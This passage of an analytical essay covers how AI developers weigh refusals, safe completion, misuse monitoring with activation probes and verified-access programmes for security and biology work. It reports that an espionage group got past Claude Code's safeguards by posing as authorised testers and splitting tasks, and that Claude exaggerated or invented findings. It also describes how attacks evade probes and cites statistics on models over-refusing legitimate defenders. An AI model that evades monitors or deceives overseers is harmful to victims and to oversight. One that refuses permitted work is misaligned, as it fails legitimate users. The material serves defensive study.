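Suppose p is 2%, so the odds of malice are 1 to 49. If 20% of malicious users and 40% of legitimate ones say they are authorised to test a system, the claim halves the odds and p falls to about 1%. With H at 50, the case for answering becomes clearer. If the shares are reversed, the claim doubles the odds and raises p to nearly 4%, and the model should refuse. A claim of authorisation can therefore be a reason for suspicion if attackers have learned to make it and busy professionals don't bother.

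In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that models refused legitimate requests more often when users said they had permission. They collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The students who mentioned it might have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers removed the claims and retested the same requests. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

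It is harder to say whether the models were wrong to be suspicious. Campbell and colleagues call the effect a failure, and for these students it was. But everyone in the competition was a defender, so the data do not measure how often attackers make the same claim. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate this claim with jailbreaks, where false claims of authority are common. The refusal figures are also somewhat inflated, because the method counted vague or evasive help as refusal.

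The students' choice of words mattered too. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals much better from a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning than from a list of such terms, so the models seem to have been reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. That mistake is more sophisticated than matching keywords, but it still leads models to refuse defenders, who have to talk about attacks in order to stop them. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. They refused no requests about analysing logs, but after two more years of model development, newer safeguards blocked Hugging Face from doing that task.

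Saebo and colleagues tried a similar experiment on five newer models, adding a line or two of background to 50 tasks. The background presented the user as a student, a member of a security team, a paid tester or someone measuring the model's abilities. It barely changed the behavior of three models. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, down from 53% to as low as 37%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, down from 55% to as low as 21%. Ignoring these unproven stories may have been the best policy available, since an attacker could have pasted in whichever one worked best.

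### From refusal to safe completion

A model can also give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. Suppose p is 1%, B is 1 and H is 200. A full answer has an expected value of 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01, and a refusal has a value of zero. If a partial answer keeps 60% of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm, its expected value is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 20, or about 0.39, which is higher than either.

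*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to look for such answers. OpenAI's earlier models had learned to judge whether the user's intent was harmful, and then either to comply in full or to refuse. That made them sensitive to wording. The researchers asked o3, one of those models, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework material from a distance. It gave detailed specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when a second request for the same information sounded slightly more sinister.

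Safe completion shifts attention from the user's intent to the content of the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines its behaviour. Automatic graders give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

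r = h × s

A complete but seriously unsafe answer might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so with h = 0.1 and s = 1 it gets a reward of 0.1. A partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing someone to a licensed professional, so the model can still get a reward when it has to withhold what the user asked for.

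The formula does not include p. The safety score depends on OpenAI's written policy, whose test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The people who write the policy have to decide in advance how much detail is too much for an unknown reader, so they make the guess about p and H for the model. Intent can still matter. If users say they want to blow up a building, the model must refuse under the policy to give them even general information that it would give to someone else.

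Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one trained for safe completion and one trained to refuse, but otherwise trained the same way, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. Safe completion made the model safer on ambiguous requests and somewhat more helpful. Outside reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The gain in safety is small, but the added helpfulness did not make the model less safe overall. On openly malicious requests, the safe-completion version made a few more mistakes, which the researchers think were probably minor.

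The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI's first model trained with safe completion. GPT-5's safety score on ambiguous requests was nine percentage points higher. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from safe completion.

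Other researchers have kept refusals but tried to make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's activations so that the model still declines the same requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. This is kinder to legitimate users, though it doesn't help them with the original task.

### Why vague answers can be unsafe

A natural way to give a partial answer is to leave out the details. The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows this for some topics. For example, a model asked about car thieves' most effective strategies may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. *OpenSafeIntent* tested whether such answers are safe.

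The test has 115 matched sets of benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts, each with four rewordings of the ambiguous prompt. One AI model wrote the prompts, another checked them, and then four people reviewed the results. The researchers ran 20 models on the sets and had an AI grader score each answer for harm and helpfulness.

Their main measure of consistency is Triplet Safety, the share of sets in which a model's answers to all three versions are safe. If three of a model's nine answers across three sets are unsafe, its average safety is 67% however the failures are spread. Its Triplet Safety is also 67% if all three failures are in one set, but zero if each set contains one. Models with similar average safety differed considerably in Triplet Safety. The researchers also measured utility, which is an answer's helpfulness if it is safe and zero if it isn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best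 model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across all 20 models was 0.42. A perfect score is unattainable because there is often little safe help to give in response to a malicious request.

To see what went wrong with ambiguous requests, the researchers sorted the answers by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
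| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals were too rare to include. Vague answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, so staying general does not seem to have made answers safer. The researchers' explanation is that an answer can omit every step and still reveal how something works and where it is weak. For example, an overview of how thieves steal cars shows a would-be thief which weaknesses to look for. A reframed answer would help an owner protect a car, perhaps by recommending a particular lock and explaining how to fit it. This answer can be as specific as the owner likes, because its details are about protecting the car.

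The table probably exaggerates the benefit of reframing. Models chose how to answer each prompt instead of being randomly assigned a style, and they may have been more likely to reframe requests that were less dangerous to begin with. The AI grader was also least reliable on ambiguous requests. Its harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human rating by 0.78, while a single human typically differed from the others by 0.56. Still, the gap between 58% and 19% is large, and the explanation fits another result. Models were less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked for a plan, perhaps because a step-by-step plan looks more dangerous than an explanation that reveals just as much.

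For about a quarter of the ambiguous tasks, small changes in wording that kept the prompt's meaning also changed whether a model's answer was safe. In another 21%, every answer was unsafe. Anyone who gets a safe answer in the first group can reword the question and may get an unsafe one. Yuan and colleagues had found the same weakness in o3, and safe completion may have reduced it but hasn't removed it.

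A model sometimes gives an unsafe answer even though it can identify the danger. The researchers took prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models classed a full answer as appropriate. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often classed a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate, though they had given the unsafe details anyway. Better judgement would help when a model misses the danger, but when it identifies the danger and still gives the details, the finished answer needs to be checked. Refusals need the same check, since Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT sometimes stated a refusal and then supplied detailed guidance on surveillance.

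### Where partial answers fall short

Safe completion avoids some of the difficulty of judging intent, because the model gives only answers that would be safe to give anyone. It works best when the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part. A worried parent who asks about a poison mostly needs to know the symptoms and whom to call, not the lethal dose. A security tester hired to show a client that an attack works needs more than an overview, but the model can give the tester only what it could safely give a criminal who sent the same request.

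Hugging Face's log is a middle case. The commands in it were dangerous, but the staff wanted a timeline of the intrusion and a list of the credentials the attacker had touched, which would have given an outsider little help with a new attack. A safeguard that judged the output might have let much of this through. The filters reacted to the request, and a model trained in safe completion can't offer a careful answer if a filter blocks the request first. Filters that judged the output would probably have helped Hugging Face more than further training of the model. They would be slower and more expensive, since the provider would have to let the model do the work before deciding whether to release it.

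Judging each answer separately can fail because, as Irregular points out, someone can divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A tool for finding ways into a network, for instance, is little more than a list of addresses and code that tries to connect to them. A model could give a safe answer to every request and still supply the whole tool, and a safeguard could detect this only by comparing the requests.

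## Looking for misuse in records of use

A developer that keeps records can combine weak signs of malice across a user's requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each request a particular user sends is 1.5 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies the odds that this user is an attacker by 1.5. The probability is 0.015% after one request and rises to 25% after twenty, when the odds have grown about 3,300-fold.

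This calculation overestimates how much can be learned from the records because it treats every request as new evidence. A paid security tester follows much the same steps as an intruder, so later requests may only confirm that somebody is probing a network. It is easier to tell from records what a user is working on than whether anyone gave permission for it.

Records also contain information that a single request doesn't, such as how quickly requests arrive, how many organisations they concern and when the user stops for the night.

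### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected from records of use in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases. Its operators posed as authorised security testers and gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

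Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person can work. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation's extent, banning accounts as it found them, and notifying victims and the authorities. The detection came too late for the organisations already breached, because the evidence had built up only as the attack went on.

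Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. People also needed to check Claude's results between stages, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Klein thinks the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. Anthropic's estimate is compatible with Klein's account if it covers only the running of the attacks and not the preparation, but a reader who saw only the percentage could easily underestimate how much people did.

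Outsiders had other doubts. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objects that the report has no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all standard ones that existing tools can detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had actually sped up. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun accusing the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

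Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of Murray's objection, but the public still can't check how much the AI did. Monitoring gave Anthropic a clearer view of the operation, but the best evidence is in the company's own records, so almost everyone else has to take its word.

The attribution to the Chinese state also rests partly on those records. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have paused for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. If so, the case is weak evidence of how well monitoring would catch someone trying to hide.

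### From a cheap screen to a banned account

Having a second large model read every conversation could double the cost of providing the service. Developers therefore screen all traffic with a cheaper method, often a probe, which reads activations the model has already computed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, at almost no extra cost.

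A larger model then checks the conversations that the screen flags. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat Anthropic's system, no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

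People then investigate the cases that still look suspicious, and can examine the rest of the account's activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says a case may get detailed human review or be dismissed as low-risk. If OpenAI decides the user has committed a bannable offence, it may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI sometimes refers a case to the police.

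All this sorting is necessary because malicious use is rare. Take a million conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and a screen that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It produces 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The screen wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in 200, but there are 10,000 innocent conversations for every malicious one. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one innocent conversation in 10,500.

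Suppose a larger model reviews the flagged conversations and confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Investigators then receive about 86 malicious conversations and 100 innocent ones, so 46% of their cases are malicious. At half an hour per case, they have 93 hours of work instead of more than 2,500. The review also dismisses nine or ten malicious conversations that the screen caught, in addition to the five that the screen missed.

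The gain depends on the reviewer and the screen making different mistakes. If both mistake security professionals for attackers, as the filters that blocked Hugging Face's staff did, the reviewer will receive the false alarms that are hardest for it to recognize. If it confirms 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, investigators get 1,000 innocent conversations, and only 8% of the alarms they receive are right. Even if 46% were right, automatically banning the flagged accounts would punish more innocent users than guilty ones.

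### Probes on live models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to build a good enough screen. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with hacking. Their examples included attack requests, harmless security questions that resembled them, and ordinary traffic. The probes classified only users' messages, not Gemini's answers.

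The researchers tested the probes on inputs chosen to differ in kind from the training examples. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole input, with the probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
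| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests reworded by an AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long inputs because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. If ten tokens in 900,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.00001. The selected probe instead takes the highest average over any stretch of ten tokens, which is still 1 if those ten tokens are consecutive. But searching a long input for its worst part also creates more chances for a false alarm. A variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack in the long inputs but wrongly flagged 82% of the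 harmless ones.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination made fewer errors, weighted by importance, than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini services. They remain weak against people who adapt to them, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages, which a record of the conversation ought to expose.

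Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) made more use of the conversation's history in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November study by the company Reflection AI. They trained a probe on the company's model, Beam. The probe updates a running memory with each token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The training data contained more than a million labelled passages in about 52,000 conversations, slightly over half of which came from deployment data. The rest came from outside suppliers and an automated system that tried to get models to help with attacks.

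In new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model reading the text, caught 72.7%. At the same setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test conversations, many of which concerned security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. With 64 people using Beam at once, running the probe on a fifth processor, in addition to the four running Beam, slowed Beam's output by 0.6%. When the probe shared one of the four, the slowdown was 4.8%.

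These results are close to the invented figures for the million conversations. At this setting, the probe caught 94.1% of conversations that contained something harmful. If it did as well on a million coding sessions that included 100 attacks, it would raise 94 true alarms and about 5,600 false ones. A stricter setting caught 80.2% of harmful conversations and flagged 0.09% of coding sessions, which would give 80 true alarms and 900 false ones. About 8% of those alarms would be right, so even a very good probe needs a reviewer to check its alarms.

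In the stricter setting, the probe's performance also depended heavily on the kind of traffic. It caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated system but 72.7% of those in the deployment data, which is closer to what a developer would face. The probe was also less useful on isolated requests, where the language models were better than the probe at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests when false alarms had to be rare.

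Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. With the probe, the share of attempts that both succeeded and went undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. But the attacker had developed these attacks without feedback from the probe, which a real attacker would get.

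An alarm can also come too late to prevent harm. Of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, 795 set off the probe only after the first harmful passage, and another 168 never set it off.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

A probe learns to reproduce labels, so a score of 93.1% means that it usually agrees with whoever labelled the test. For Reflection AI's probe, an AI judge assigned the labels using a fixed set of questions about the company's policy. In the training scenarios that the company built, tasks such as writing repairs always counted as harmless, scanning a network counted as harmful only if it had a malicious purpose, and stealing credentials always counted as harmful. Paid testers sometimes take credentials with a client's permission, so even the rule on credentials is a choice that can inconvenience legitimate users.

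The judge labelled a passage only when every line of questioning it had left open led to the same answer. Alfano and colleagues excluded the other passages from both the training signal and the scoring. That probably made the labels more consistent, but it also removed many of the cases on which people would disagree, so the probe may be much less accurate on ambiguous requests than its reported accuracy suggests. The judge also made mistakes on clearer cases. When the researchers looked at passages that the judge had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged, many appeared to be harmful.

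Google had security experts label its short attack requests and the harmless questions that resembled them. Experts are a sensible choice, but those who scored the *CyberDualEval* tasks often disagreed.

Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber the others, so it makes sense to protect them from false alarms. But this disadvantages security workers, whose harmless questions set off the selected probe nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests did. A better understanding of Gemini might reduce both kinds of error, but people would still have to decide how many defenders it is acceptable to interrupt to stop one attacker.

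### What monitoring costs

The two-stage system has to screen a million conversations to find about 86 malicious ones. Investigators never see most of the innocent ones, but the small risk from each conversation adds up for people who use a model often. Someone who has 1,000 innocent conversations in a year will almost certainly trip the screen at least once, and there is nearly a 10% chance that an investigator will read one of them. The chance is higher for a security tester, whose conversations may also contain a client's secrets.

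A probe can run without anyone storing the text, but comparing requests over weeks requires the developer to keep records. Keeping them longer can reveal more patterns, but it also means a leak could expose more data. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says that the company monitors use with privacy safeguards and clear review processes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses.

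Monitoring also gives a developer power over its customers. OpenAI writes the rules, looks for violations, decides whether one has occurred and hears the appeal. A mistaken ban could put a small company that built its product on a model out of business before any court heard the case. The company may also struggle to defend itself, because the developer can't explain exactly what triggered the alarm without showing attackers what to avoid. An outside body could hear appeals in confidence, but it too would then see private conversations.

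Even a developer that monitors all its traffic sees only part of what an attacker does. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. Suppose the user who sent twenty suspicious requests had divided them as evenly as possible among three companies. A company that saw all twenty would put the probability of malice at 25%, but none of the three would put it above 0.2%. Some attackers avoid the companies altogether. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers had installed open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, where no AI company monitors the models' use.

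The harmful part may not appear in any company's records. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes research in which fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from better-protected models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful ability. The company that supplied those answers could have checked every one and found nothing wrong.

Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did with its indicators. This exposes few innocent people, but it helps only after one company has noticed something. To catch a project that looks harmless to each company on its own, they would have to pool records about users none of them suspects. If they also shared lists of banned users, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model.

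## Granting access according to who the user is

Filters, trained refusals and monitoring rely on what a user sends, and a user who means harm can choose what to send. A developer can also ask for evidence about who the user is. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for this with the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer may need the answer, and so may someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. Either can invent a job in the chat, but a passport, a university post or a government certificate is harder to fake.

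### From a sensitive topic to a permission

Under Wybitul's proposal, a developer and outside experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories. Existing biosafety rules mostly rank whole organisms, which is too coarse, so the experts would divide work on a dangerous pathogen into steps, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and judge how often people carry out each step for harmless purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

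Each category would have its own check. Anyone could ask about basic biology. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, would require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per user. The question about surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. As the model answered, the system would classify the output and look up the user's permissions. If the user lacked the required permission, the system would show which check to complete. If the classifier was unsure, the system could let the model answer but keep more detailed records.

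Splitting a project into innocent-looking questions no longer helps a user much, because the system refuses requests in sensitive categories by default. The user needs the credential for each part, however they word it.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them mean harm. Each legitimate user gains one unit of benefit from an answer, and each malicious user would do 200 units of harm. A developer that can't tell them apart should refuse them all. If a check admits 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the malicious ones, it lets in 784 legitimate users and one malicious user, for a net gain of 584 units. The chance that an admitted user means harm is about 0.13%, down from 2%.

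The check still leaves out 196 legitimate users, and admitting a few malicious users would erase the gain. If four of the 20 got in, they would do 800 units of harm, more than the benefit to everyone else. If each could do 1,000 units of harm, one would be enough to outweigh that benefit. A developer therefore needs a much stricter check for help with pathogens than for help with ordinary hacking.

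Wybitul argues that verification is a clear improvement when developers ask for it only where the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can still accept the refusal, and a strict enough check should deter nearly all attackers. Legitimate users are indeed no worse off at first, but a developer with a separate route for professionals has less reason to reduce needless refusals for everyone else. The argument is weaker on safety, because an attacker who passes the check gets help that a refusal would have denied them.

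Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that even a clumsy system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries come disproportionately from people who work on pathogens, and a microbiologist might run into the requirement every day.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

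OpenAI began a scheme of this kind in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman called the model the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale (Fortune, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

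In April, OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the most thoroughly vetted customers would also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Willison (2026) notes that the basic check needed only a photograph of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, but the best tools required a separate application.

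The scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers the programme has had since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

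| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because Sol itself had learned to refuse these requests and kept refusing after OpenAI removed the filters. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a tool to take over accounts.

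The test measures willingness to answer, not whether the people in Daybreak Red are legitimate. A thief with a stolen Red account could expect about the same 95%. The test is also a poor guide to skill. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in part of Chrome into a full attack, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Much of what Red users gain is therefore permission to use abilities that the public model already has.

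OpenAI controls entry to both tiers through identity checks and legal attestations, which are formal statements that applicants can be held to. It also restricts what approved users may do and monitors them. In September, it began requiring individuals to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November with stricter conditions. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Organisations already in Daybreak Red need separate approval, and OpenAI tells them to check that their requests come from internet addresses on an approved list.

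### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but not to the general public or independent researchers. According to Mosk, partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software.

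This is close to the strictest of the three approaches in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving defenders an advantage over attackers. The framework recommends promoting low-risk abilities widely, controlling access to riskier ones, and reserving the most dangerous for a few carefully vetted defenders.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the new partners. Anthropic expected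 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools eventually, but said nobody had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release.

Ten days later, the US government imposed export controls that added another criterion, nationality. They required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and from Fable 5, the public version. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. According to GovCon Wire, the government first restored access to Mythos 5 for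 a limited group of American infrastructure organisations. It lifted the controls at the end of June.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos models through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
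| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the Defense tier in two days, after checking the applicant's identity and description of their work. Approval for Red Team Access takes longer and requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year's business registration, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It reviews applicants for the Specialized tier together with the US government, but is moving existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new review for current models.

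To enforce these permissions, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with safeguards that block or limit Fable in risky areas. Anyone who gets around those safeguards can therefore reach some of Mythos's abilities without passing an identity check. OpenAI has a similar weakness, because its public model keeps many of the abilities it refuses to use.

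Wybitul suggests a way to avoid this. A developer could train a model to keep certain knowledge, such as virology, in a separate module that switches on only when needed. The system would stop the model if the module became active for an unauthorised user. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. Wybitul presents the idea as untested, and it would require developers to control where a model stores what it knows. A better understanding of models' internals would therefore make access rules stronger here, but it would not help anyone decide who should have access.

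### Biologists and older licences

OpenAI runs similar schemes for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model in April, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations another route, through OpenAI's ordinary models, and asks how they plan to use them. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions, which OpenAI assesses partly on their biosafety and security controls. In describing that programme, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder beneficial research. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists who want to use Mythos 5.2.

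OpenAI's biology schemes are designed for organisations, while its security programme also admits individuals. This difference is reasonable because many good security researchers work alone with a laptop, but most biologists need a laboratory, and laboratories usually have someone responsible for safety.

Governments have licensed dangerous materials this way for decades. An American laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria must register with the government, and the people who handle them must pass a federal security check. Licensing is easier for materials in one respect, because an inspector can count vials and compare them with the records, whereas a model's answer can be copied any number of times. But an AI developer can record everything an approved user asks, while a chemical supplier rarely sees what happens after a delivery.

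These licences have not kept out every dangerous person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008, before the evidence could be tested at trial.

### What a verified identity leaves open

A professional certificate is evidence that someone knows how to test a network, but not that they have permission to test a particular one. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That is closer to evidence of purpose, but Anthropic normally has only the team's word for it. Legal attestations also rely on the user's word, though they probably deter people with a career to lose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges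 that the measures will not prevent all misuse.

Monitoring should catch some dishonest insiders, and both companies rely on it. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep records of their use, for 30 days by default for Mythos. But monitoring is harder among approved users, because an attack request that would be suspicious from a member of the public is routine for a red team. The only sign of a dishonest team member may be an attack on a system the team isn't authorised to test. OpenAI advises its customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and a monitor could then compare the model's actions with what they specified.

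Attackers can also steal accounts. Hardware keys help protect people's sign-ins, but the companies also have to protect API keys, the codes that let a program use a model without anyone signing in. Anthropic makes API keys expire within seven days in its lowest tier and forbids them in the other two. From 15 December it will forbid them in all three. These measures make a stolen password or API key much less useful. They help much less if an attacker controls an approved user's computer, because the requests then come from that user's machine after a genuine sign-in.

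Verification also takes some privacy from honest users. Anthropic's check may involve a photo ID and a selfie, which Persona holds on Anthropic's behalf. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to sensitive requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Such records would be particularly valuable to an attacker because they could show which defenders were working on which unrepaired flaws.

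### Defenders who are left out

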